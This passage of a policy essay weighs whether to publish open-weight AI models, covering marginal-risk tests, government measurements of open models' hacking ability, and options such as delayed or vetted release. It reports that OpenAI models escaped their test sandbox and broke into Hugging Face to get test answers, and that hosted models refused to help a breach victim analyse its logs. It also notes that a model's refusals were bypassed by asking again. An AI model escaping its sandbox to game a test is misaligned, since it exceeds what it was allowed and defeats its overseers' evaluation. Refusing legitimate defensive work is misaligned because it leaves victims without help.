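The test can also mislead when many developers apply it separately. Suppose ten of them publish equally capable models. Withholding any one model would prevent almost no crime, because offenders would use one of the other nine. Yet together the ten releases account for all 300 extra crimes in the example, at a cost of $15 million. The total risk can also grow over time if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, because every release can still pass the test.

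A small company deciding whether to publish can reasonably consider only its own release, but a government with influence over several developers should consider their releases together. No government has influence over all of them, so no single government could save the full $15 million.

### How far open models trail

The capability gap between open and hosted models affects how much a release adds. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

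AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking codes, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February. In a longer test, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025.

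The simulated network had no staff defending it, so the test is weaker evidence about well-defended targets. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune them for the tasks.

The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2, and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. An offender who attacks hundreds of targets may prefer a weaker model at that price.

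Moonshot then released Kimi K3, a more capable model that anyone could download. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that in tests by the American and British governments, K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 also did better than GLM-5.2 on the testers' preliminary evaluations, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

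The gap gives defenders time to find and fix flaws. Four months may be enough for a large software company, but is less likely to be enough for a hospital that takes a year to install an update.

The gap between open and hosted models may change. In April 2026, AISI saw unusually large jumps in two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models followed four to seven months behind, they would have matched these two between August and November. But AISI warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

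### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction can accept that most offenders have alternatives and still argue for waiting, because a developer can publish weights later but can't take them back once they are released. The model's safeguards may not help much either. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

This affects who should have to prove what. Özcan and colleagues think developers should publish advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. They warn against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. Kapoor's test instead depends on whether there is evidence that a release would add to the danger. When the evidence is thin, the first approach favours waiting and the second tends to favour release.

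The choice between them should probably depend on how bad the worst outcome could be. With ordinary fraud, society can observe the harm from one release and be more careful about the next. With a model that might help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the first clear evidence could be an outbreak. Weak enforcement is also a more serious problem in that case, because the threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die or wants to be caught.

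The number of crimes is another concern. Ball believes that enforcing the law after the fact should remain the main response to criminal uses of AI. But he imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day, with police left to chase each one while the developer has little duty to prevent any of them. He considers it unjust to put that whole burden on taxpayers. If the fraudsters were abroad, the police would have even less chance of keeping up.

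Ball proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies, overseen by government, certify that developers meet a high standard of care. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This would remove some of the liability that Shavell wanted alongside regulation, but for open weights the loss might be small, because such lawsuits are hard to win. A bigger problem is that a developer of open weights can't guarantee several of the safeguards Ball lists, such as monitoring for illicit requests.

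### The case for release

Open models also help people defend themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack with their safety filters off. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The intrusion left more than 17,000 log entries, far more than Hugging Face's security staff could read quickly.

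Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading hosted models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. The models refused because the logs were full of working attack code, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. In a statement that Uren quotes, it said this let it do in hours "what would usually take days". The stolen passwords in the logs also never left its computers.

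Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in telling this story. The case still shows a drawback of strict safeguards. A hosting company could raise the 30% in the worked example by refusing any request that looks like hacking, but it would also turn away more victims. The hospital's staff could face the same refusals after the extortionist's attack, when their logs would contain patients' data.

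Anthropic offers a model with fewer restrictions, Mythos 5, to about 150 approved organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. Hugging Face wasn't one of them, though OpenAI has since invited it into a similar programme. ORF Middle East argues that nobody drawing up such a list can predict who will be attacked next, and that a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta is unlikely to be on one. Giving victims emergency access quickly would answer part of this objection, but it wouldn't help an organisation that can't legally send its data to a foreign company.

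Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, but in the government tests of Kimi K3, American hosted models were still well ahead of it at hacking. ORF Middle East therefore goes too far when it says restrictions have moved the frontier to China.

Open weights also benefit researchers. AISI uses them for some of its safety research, including work that requires direct access to a model's internal numbers. The economic benefits are harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% to national economies, but acknowledge that few studies examine open-weight models themselves.

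Releasing weights also reduces dependence on a few companies and governments. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud centres and 30 have centres that offer the chips AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. Most other countries can't train a leading model, so downloading one is their main alternative to renting one from abroad. When the American order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two of its models, foreign customers could do nothing about it, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

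The same paper argues that restrictions could make misuse harder to see by pushing people towards unapproved tools, smuggled chips and less regulated providers. Its best evidence is an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The case shows that determined buyers evade chip controls, but it is weak evidence of how criminals would respond to restrictions on model weights. Someone who runs a downloaded model is already hidden, so a restriction could hardly make him harder to see. The argument is stronger for honest users, who might move from a well-run local model to an obscure foreign service.

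The paper instead proposes building controls into chips, which could record when someone retrains a model or limit unapproved work. This might eventually help with the largest models, but it would do nothing about the many chips people already own and would raise serious privacy questions.

### Between publishing and withholding

Developers can also delay a release, remove dangerous abilities from a model or limit who gets it.

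| Choice | Main benefit | Main weakness | Most useful against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the release | Defenders get time to fix flaws | Another developer may publish first | Hacking |
| Remove dangerous abilities | Everyone can still download the rest | Someone may train them back in, and defenders lose them too | Abuse images, biological weapons |
| Offer hosted access to vetted users | The company keeps its logs and can cut people off | Many victims won't be on the list | Hacking, biological weapons |
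| Give weights to vetted users | Users keep their data private | One leak makes the model public | Misuse by casual offenders |

Delaying a release helps most when the harm depends on flaws that someone can fix. If a delay gave software companies time to fix the flaws behind 20 of the 30 added crimes in the worked example, it would save $1 million. Delaying an image model by six months, however, would mostly postpone the abuse images. During the delay, a developer can offer the model as a hosted service and learn how people misuse it.

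Moonshot tried to remove hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping its general programming skills. It took hacking-related material out of the training data and the exercises it used to improve the model. According to AsiaOne, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, which means it failed twice as often.

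This is probably harder to undo than training a model to refuse requests, because an offender has to supply the missing knowledge instead of removing the refusals. But K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than K3. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model that is weaker than the best hosted models can meet that standard even if it is the strongest hacking tool available for download.

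Removing the data can also hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check and secure old software, and a model trained on less data about attacks may be worse at that. Companies have limited reason to accept this drawback voluntarily, and Casper and colleagues note that private developers currently have little incentive to build robust safeguards for their most advanced open models.

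Vetted access can mean letting approved users run a model whose weights the developer keeps, or giving them the weights. Under Project Glasswing, approved companies use Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure, as Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) describes. Anthropic keeps the weights, so it can still cut a user off. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that in future, developers might give the weights of some high-stakes models only to verified users for approved purposes. It compares this to restricted medical databases and concedes that such a system would need careful new design.

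The second form is much riskier. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Developers could mark each copy to discourage leaks, but after a leak the mark would only help identify the leaker, and the weights would still be public.

For most models, testing before publication and removing the most harmful training data seem more sensible than withholding the weights, because offenders can download other models and honest users gain a lot from open release. If a model would clearly improve on the hacking tools anyone can download, offering only hosted access for the first few months would give defenders useful time with fairly little downside. A model that gives real help with mass killing should stay hosted, with access only for vetted users, unless its developer can remove that ability and show that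 retraining doesn't restore it. Weak enforcement is a good reason to withhold the weights of such a model even if the chance of disaster is small.
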